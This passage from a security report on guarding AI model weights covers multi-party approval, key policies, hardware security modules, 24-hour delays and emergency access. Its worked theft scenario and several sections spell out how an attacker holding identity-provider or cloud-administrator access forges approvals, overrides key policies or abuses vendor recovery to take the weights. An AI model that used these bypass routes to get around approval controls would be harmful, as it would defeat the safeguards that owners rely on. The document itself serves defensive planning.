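
These questions are a reason to choose approvers who know the company's infrastructure plans, rather than choosing only for seniority. A busy executive may be harder to pressure than an engineer but know less about which sites need a copy. An auditor or other outsider will know even less, unless the company shares its plans in advance. A quorum can include one approver who understands the operation and another who doesn't depend on the requester's managers, but the company should then not assume that both judged the same things.

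### When approval becomes a formality

Requiring approval for every use of the weights would make careful judgement impractical. Suppose that 50 researchers each open the weights twice a day and every request needs two approvals. At 6.4 minutes each, those 200 daily approvals would take 21 hours, or more than four hours a day for each of five approvers. Companies would be unlikely to accept that, so the approvers would probably spend only a few seconds on each request. They would also get used to approving, and might treat a rare request for a full copy of the weights in the same way.

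This is a good argument for RAND's approach of requiring several people's approval only for copies and sensitive code, and limiting output for daily work. It also affects how much to expect from Anthropic's two-party rule for "model weight access". If that rule applies every time a researcher opens the weights, the second party probably approves many requests out of habit.

The evidence that frequency itself causes this is indirect. Workload and a low sense of risk made nurses skip checks, but Westbrook and colleagues' results do not isolate the effect of the number of checks. Some routine approvals may be worth keeping even if nobody thinks hard about them. An outsider with one stolen account still needs a second person to approve the request, and a dishonest employee has to log a request that a colleague could notice. A company can keep them for these reasons without treating them as evidence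 that anyone has judged the request.

If one approval covered a month of work, approvers would receive fewer requests and have time to consider each one properly, but this would bring back the weakness of standing approvals. Zhao and colleagues recommend that hospitals concentrate double-checks on higher-risk situations and provide the staff and tools to do them independently. For weights, that would mean separate approval for each full copy and each change to the protective code, and automatic limits for most other work.

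## Where approvals are enforced and who can change the rules

Even if all the approvers hold their own keys, read the real request and refuse it, their refusal protects the weights only if the enforcement point controls access to every usable copy. Anyone who can replace that component, change its settings or reach the weights by another route needs no approvals. The administrators of the identity provider and of the cloud account that holds the weights are the people most likely to have this power. An intruder who controls the identity provider can usually log in as any of these administrators.

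### Approvals in a ticketing tool

The simplest enforcement point is a tool that gives an engineer's account temporary permission once a colleague approves. AWS's *Temporary elevated access management (TEAM)* describes an open-source application that does this and removes the access when the approved period ends.

The storage service that holds the weights checks only whether an account has permission. A cloud administrator can therefore grant permission by hand, without an approval ticket, and an auditor who reads only the tickets will find nothing wrong. An administrator of the identity provider can also impersonate the colleague whose approval is required and approve the request.

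Ordinary users may also be able to bypass approval if the tool has a flaw. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2025-1969*, a user of TEAM could alter a valid request and fake an approval until AWS fixed the flaw in version 1.2.2. The entry gives the flaw a general severity score of 5.3 out of 10, but for a company that relied on TEAM to guard its weights, it would have removed the protection of a second approver.

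AWS's hosted approval service has the same weakness because approvers vote through AWS's sign-on service, IAM Identity Center. AWS (2026) added emailed codes to stop Identity Center administrators from resetting an approver's credentials and voting in her place, but an administrator who also controls her email can still do so.

### Approvals in a cloud key policy

An encrypted weight file is useless without its data key, so a company can enforce its approval rule when the cloud's key service decrypts that key. The service checks the key policy, a document attached to each key that lists the accounts that may use it and the conditions they must meet. An ordinary key policy does not check how many people approved a request, so the company has to require approvals for changing the policy or for joining the group of accounts it names.

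By default, a cloud administrator can get round the restrictions on an encryption key. The standard policy in AWS's *Default key policy* gives control of the key to the "account principal", meaning the whole account and its administrators. Anjuna, a software vendor, warns in its manual *Updating the KMS policy to authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves* that if a key accepts the account's general permission rules, any administrator of those rules can write one that bypasses the key policy, even if that policy lets only approved software use the key.

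A company can shut its administrators out by leaving the account principal off the key's policy. AWS discourages this because the key may become unmanageable. If the policy names a single user and somebody deletes that user, nobody in the company can change the policy. AWS's command for rewriting a policy normally checks for the risk of such a lockout. AWS advises skipping the check only to prevent the person making the change from changing the policy again.

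Even then, the company's policy is not final, because the owner of an unmanageable key can ask AWS Support to restore access, and a thief with enough control of the company's account could try the same.

### Approvals in a hardware security module

A module that checks approvers' signatures does not depend on either administrator being trustworthy, and it can also protect its own settings. AWS CloudHSM can require a quorum to set the quorum numbers or switch the quorum off. AWS says the quorum for changing the numbers must be at least as high as the quorum for managing users. In its example, however, a module starts with two approvals for managing users and one for changing the numbers. Until somebody raises the requirement for changes to two, which is the first step in the example, one administrator could presumably lower both.

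Requiring a quorum to manage the module does not protect the weights unless using the key that decrypts them also requires one. In CloudHSM, the owner sets a key's quorum when generating, importing or unwrapping the key. If a company forgot this step, one account could use the key alone, even if changing the list of administrators required several approvals.

Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview* describes modules reserved for one customer, whose administrators approve changes with control keys that they create outside Google's cloud. After one administrator proposes a change, the required number must sign it and somebody must carry it out within 24 hours, or the proposal lapses. Google Cloud's *Create and manage a Single-tenant Cloud HSM instance* sets a minimum of three quorum members, and its *Cloud HSM architecture* requires at least two to approve. But developers can create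 and use ordinary keys in these modules without any quorum. If such a key protected the weights, an intruder with the right cloud account could use the module to decrypt the data key without any administrator's approval.

Cloud administrators can also do damage without reading anything, because if they delete the Google Cloud project that contains the modules, nobody can recover the keys. Google advises customers to put a lock on the project to prevent this.

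| Where the company counts approvals | What an identity provider administrator can do | What a cloud account administrator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ticketing tool behind the company login | Approve as anybody | Grant the access without a ticket |
| Key policy, default form | Log in as a cloud administrator and override the policy | Override the policy |
| Key policy that excludes the account's administrators | Log in as an account that the policy names | Ask the vendor to restore control |
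| Module that requires signatures for each use of the key | Disable accounts, but not sign | Possibly delete the module and its keys, but not sign |

### Changing the roster

Suppose a module requires two of three signatures for every copy, but one administrator can register new approvers. He can then register two keys that he holds himself and sign twice, authorizing a copy alone. More generally, a rule is only as strong as the easiest change that would let somebody evade it, such as adding an approver, replacing a key, lowering the quorum or redirecting requests to a different enforcement point.

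Roster changes therefore need at least as many approvals as the copy itself, with the same independence. Otherwise, an intruder who can forge the approvals for a roster change can register his own keys and no longer needs the identity provider.

Commercial products mostly require more than one person to approve a change to the approval rules. AWS requires an active team to approve any change to its members or threshold (*UpdateApprovalTeam*), as well as its own deletion (*Administrator tasks for Multi-party approval*). These approvals pass through the same sign-on service as all the others, so an attacker who could forge ordinary approvals there could also forge approvals to change the team. In Google's modules, adding or replacing a control key takes a quorum of signatures from the existing keys, so a forged login is not enough.

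The first roster is harder, because no approvers exist yet to approve it. In AWS's service, an administrator chooses the first threshold and invites the first approvers, so a dishonest administrator could include an account of his own. The company can avoid this by having the approvers meet once, compare the fingerprints of their public keys with the list in the module, and keep a printed copy. Google warns that nobody should hold enough of the control keys to make a quorum alone, a risk that is easy to overlook when one engineer prepares all the devices.

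After that, the most frequent roster change will be a replacement for a lost key. An impostor could make the same request. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the other two approvers have to sign the replacement, and they should confirm the request with their colleague in person or by calling a number they already have.

Removing an approver can be quicker than adding one. If the security team suspects that Alice's key has been compromised, one duty officer should be able to suspend it immediately, since a suspension cannot release any weights. But an officer who suspended two of three approvers would stop all copying and leave too few people to reinstate them. A sensible rule would allow only one suspension at a time and end it after a few days unless the other approvers confirm it.

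The software that counts approvals needs as much protection as the list of approvers. RAND's SL3 measures include a "gold image", a read-only reference copy of all software that matters to the security of the weights. Staff frequently compare it with the copies in use. A difference may be a mistake, or it may mean that someone has altered the software to count one approval as two.

### Programs that read the weights

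Since nobody can approve every read by a server or a training job, the approvals have to cover the program and the place where it runs. Cloud services can check the program automatically:

1. The company builds the program and computes a hash of the complete software image.
2. The approvers sign a statement that this image may use this model's key at this site.
3. Somebody enters the hash in the key policy. AWS gives an example of a policy that permits decryption only for a matching image.
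4. The program starts in an enclave. The hardware issues a signed attestation document, which contains the hash of the running image and a public key that belongs to the enclave.
5. The key service checks the document. As AWS explains, it then encrypts its answer with the enclave's public key, so an administrator who intercepts the answer cannot read the data key.

If an engineer changes one line of the program, its hash changes, and the key service stops responding until the approvers sign again. The approvals in step 2 work only if nobody can carry out step 3 alone, but the default policy lets a cloud administrator do so.

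The destination machine needs its own check, because a thief could run an approved image on a machine he has physical access to and attack the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to have built-in identity keys, which would also let a chip prove which firmware it runs before anyone sends it data. Approvers could then specify the machines as well as the code. Chips now on sale fall short of this. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor for part of their protection, and commercial designs do not try to withstand physical attacks.

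Approving code protects the weights only if the code cannot leak them. At SL4, RAND wants the trusted environment to run only audited, signed code that returns nothing but the model's response. Training is harder to control because a training job regularly saves new copies of the weights, so the approval has to specify where it may save them. Two programs that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous together. For instance, one might save a model's internal values for debugging while another exports debugging files. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and note that current chips have no mechanism to prevent it. They see promise in chips that verify the sequence of tasks, and in restricting work to a fixed set of operations that the company has tested in combination.

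A company that releases new serving code every week and requires two approvals per release needs 104 approvals a year, which seems few enough for people to read what they sign. Some training methods would need many more. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that distant sites could train a model together by exchanging updates on physical media every day. Requiring two approvals per shipment would mean 730 a year for shipments in one direction between two sites, and the approvers would soon sign from habit. Approving the route once, and encrypting each shipment so that only the destination's hardware can decrypt it, would keep most of the protection.

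### A delay of at least 24 hours

Approver-held keys do not help much if an attacker has malware on several of the devices that use them. RAND's SL4 delay of at least 24 hours on changes to the interface code defends against this.

Suppose an intruder controls three engineers' laptops. At 11 p.m. he uses one to propose a change that allows the interface to export the weights, and the other two to approve it. Without a delay, the change could take effect by 11:15, and he could finish the export before anyone is awake. With the 24-hour delay, the engineers and colleagues whose laptops he doesn't control have a working day in which any of them may ask about a change that nobody remembers writing. The delay makes the attack much harder because he has to keep everyone from noticing the change for 24 hours.

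The delay helps only if the notice reaches people through a channel that doesn't depend on the company login, and a single objection can stop the change. If an intruder proposes a change at 11 p.m. on a Friday, the 24-hour delay ends on Saturday night, so the company should count working days or have a duty officer read every pending change. Any proposal to shorten the delay must also wait for the full delay, because an intruder would otherwise shorten it first.

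For a copy of the weights, it would make sense to start the waiting period at the last signature instead of at the request. The request may look normal to everyone, but if someone else signs it with Alice's key, a message telling her that her key was just used gives her a full day to report that she didn't sign.

A 24-hour wait delays urgent repairs, though it fits within the seven days that RAND's SL3 list allows for installing critical security updates on production systems. A day is a long time when attackers are already using a flaw, but the company can switch the interface off in the meantime.

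Existing products do not always support a delay. Google's modules cancel a proposal after 24 hours, so a company cannot put a 24-hour wait between proposal and execution. It would have to time the wait before anyone submits the proposal, using software outside the module, and make sure that nobody could submit one early.

### Emergency access

Most approval systems have some form of emergency access, a procedure for acting without the usual approvals when they are unavailable. If someone is stealing the weights, one duty officer should be able to cut the connection or disable the key alone, because it has to happen within minutes and the worst result of misuse is an outage. Nobody should be able to release the weights alone, even in an emergency, because a release can't be undone.

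Few emergencies require a new copy of the weights immediately. If a data centre fails, the other sites still have their copies, and approved programs can restart there without anyone signing. The most likely exception is a company that has lost its only working site and must restore a backup while its approvers are out of reach. Adding approvers in more time zones solves that problem better than a master password.

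If a company still wants a master credential and gives it to one administrator, that person can bypass the quorum alone. Splitting the credential into two halves, kept in separate safes controlled by different people, would preserve a quorum of two. The credential should not depend on the identity provider, because it may be needed when the provider fails.

It must also be impossible to use the credential secretly. If it is kept in a sealed envelope, anyone who checks the envelope can see whether it has been opened. For a digital credential, RAND's SL4 rule for monitoring logs is a good model. The logs travel over a one-way link to a separate network, where an intruder on the main network cannot edit them. Each use should also alert all the approvers by phone, and afterwards the company should replace the credential and have someone uninvolved review what happened.

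The vendor may have its own emergency access. For example, AWS can recover an approval team through a support ticket. It asks for the team's identifier, the identifier of a failed approval session, a statement of the business impact and a new list of approvers. An intruder with an administrator's account could supply all four, creating the failed session by making a request and letting it lapse.

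At SL5, RAND ranks the security of the weights well above keeping the system running, so it allows almost no exceptions to security policy, even when the system is down. For example, staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network to fix a critical fault.

### Lost keys

RAND's SL5 list extends this to the keys, allowing no alternative access and no way to retrieve any key that protects the weights. If the key is lost, "those data are lost forever". The reasoning is that every recovery procedure is another way in, and a state with a thousand people on the operation will study it. Google takes nearly the same position for its single-tenant modules, telling customers it cannot help them regain access if they lose a quorum of control keys.

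If the company mislays two small devices, it could permanently lose a model that was expensive to train. The likelihood depends on the size of the pool and how quickly somebody notices a missing device.

Suppose that each approver has a 2 percent chance of losing their key in a year, that the losses are independent, and that nobody replaces a key until the year ends. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the company is locked out if at least two keys are lost, which has a probability of 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12 percent. AWS advises having at least two more administrators than the quorum, so at least four for a quorum of two. With four, the company is locked out only if at least three keys are lost, and the probability falls to about 0.003 percent. However, a thief can then target any of six pairs of approvers instead of three.

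Testing the keys regularly also lowers the risk of a lockout. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) recommends a test vote every 90 days to find approvers who no longer respond. If the company checks all three keys every quarter and replaces any that are missing, it is locked out only if two disappear in the same quarter. If each key has a 0.5 percent chance of being lost in a quarter, the yearly risk under the 2-of-3 rule falls from 0.12 percent to about 0.03 percent. Both figures assume that the keys are lost independently. A fire could destroy all of them if they were in the same building, which is a reason to keep them in different places.

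Spare approvers seem compatible with RAND's rule, because any two of them use the normal procedure. A spare key that one manager keeps in a safe and can use alone would violate the rule. Google recommends registering at least one spare control key. With a quorum of two, one person can safely hold one key but not two.

A company that loses its control keys may not be locked out immediately. Google's modules keep working for up to 730 days after their last quorum-approved refresh, and ordinary use of the keys needs no quorum, so the company would have time to re-encrypt its data elsewhere. Under a rule that requires signatures for every decryption, it would lose the stored copy immediately, though it might still have copies at other sites under different keys. RAND's rule is therefore harsher for an old model in a single archive than for one that runs in five data centres.

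### Copying a model to a new data centre

Suppose an engineer, Dana, has to copy a one-terabyte model to a new data centre. Alice, Bob and Carol are the approvers under a 2-of-3 rule, and Dana is not on the roster. An attacker has taken over the company's identity provider and wants the weights on his own server. A full copy takes about two hours and 13 minutes over the one-gigabit-per-second connection. The times for people's work are illustrative.

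#### One provider for everybody

Here the approvers click a button in a web tool behind single sign-on, and the tool starts the copy after two approvals.

1. At 10 p.m. the attacker logs in as Dana and requests a copy to "the new site", giving the address of his own server. He can also see earlier requests and imitate their wording.
2. He logs in as Alice and approves, then does the same as Bob. By 10:10 he has a quorum. He could have supplied Carol's approval too.
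3. He opens Alice's and Bob's email with the same logins and deletes the notices. He can read any questions that colleagues send them.
4. The tool starts the copy. It ends at about 12:25 a.m., and he can run the model wherever he likes.

He never encountered another person or a second system. If the tool had not worked, he could have logged in as a cloud administrator and granted himself the permission. Only a limit on outgoing data or a notification on someone's personal phone might have stopped him.

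#### Approver-held keys, a roster in the module and a delay

The approvers now sign the exact request on dedicated devices, and a hardware security module holds the roster. The module requires signatures from two approvers and a small release program before it unwraps the data key and re-encrypts it for the new site's module. The program signs 24 hours after the last approver signs, if nobody has objected. It runs in an enclave and sends notice of every signature to the phones of all three approvers and the duty security officer. Changing the roster, the quorum, the delay or the program itself requires two approvers' signatures and the same wait.

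| What the attacker tries | What happens | What he can still do |
|---|---|---|
| File a request in Dana's name | It works | Put a misleading request before genuine approvers |
| Approve as Alice and Bob | The module rejects it, because a login is not a signature | Try to trick two of them into signing |
| Register his own key as Alice's replacement | The module requires two signatures from the roster | Phone Bob and Carol, pretending to be Alice |
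| Download the encrypted file from a storage administrator's account | It works, in a little over two hours | Keep the file and wait for a chance to get the data key |
| Lower the quorum or shorten the delay | The module requires two signatures, and the release program waits | Nothing new |
| Sign at 2 a.m. with malware on two approvers' devices | The signatures count, but the data key stays locked until 2 a.m. the next day | Hope that four people ignore their phones, or choose a long weekend |
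| Stop Dana's real copy | It works, because he can disable her account | Delete the cloud project and its keys, unless a lock prevents it |

He could also skip the copying procedure and attack a server that is already running the model. The approvals don't cover that. RAND's SL4 list includes a hardware limit on the protected area's total output, perhaps 5 percent of the weights' size a year. For this model that is 50 gigabytes, so a full copy would take 20 years, or two years if a tenth of the data were enough.

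#### What it costs

With the web tool, Dana spends half an hour on the request and each approver spends perhaps five minutes. With the stronger procedure, she files the request at 9:30 a.m. on Tuesday. Alice and Carol each spend an hour checking it against the construction schedule and sign by noon. The duty officer spends half an hour on the request during the wait. The release program signs at noon on Wednesday, and the copy is complete by about 2:15 p.m.

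| | Web tool behind one provider | Own keys, module and delay |
|---|---|---|
| People per copy | 3 | 4 |
| Working time per copy | 40 minutes | 3 hours |
| From starting the request to starting the copy | About an hour | 27 hours |
| Six copies a year, with quarterly key tests | 4 hours, no tests | 21 hours |
| Meeting to create the first roster | None | 40 hours (five people for a day) |
| What a thief who controls the provider still needs | Nothing | Two approvers' signatures and a day in which nobody objects |

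The release program would probably cost more than all of this, because engineers have to write it, get it audited and maintain it. Google Cloud argues that its standard permission system is less prone to mistakes and bugs than a custom arrangement of modules. Google sells that system, but the warning is fair. A bug in the release program could delay every copy, but it could not release the weights on its own, because the module still requires both approvers' signatures.
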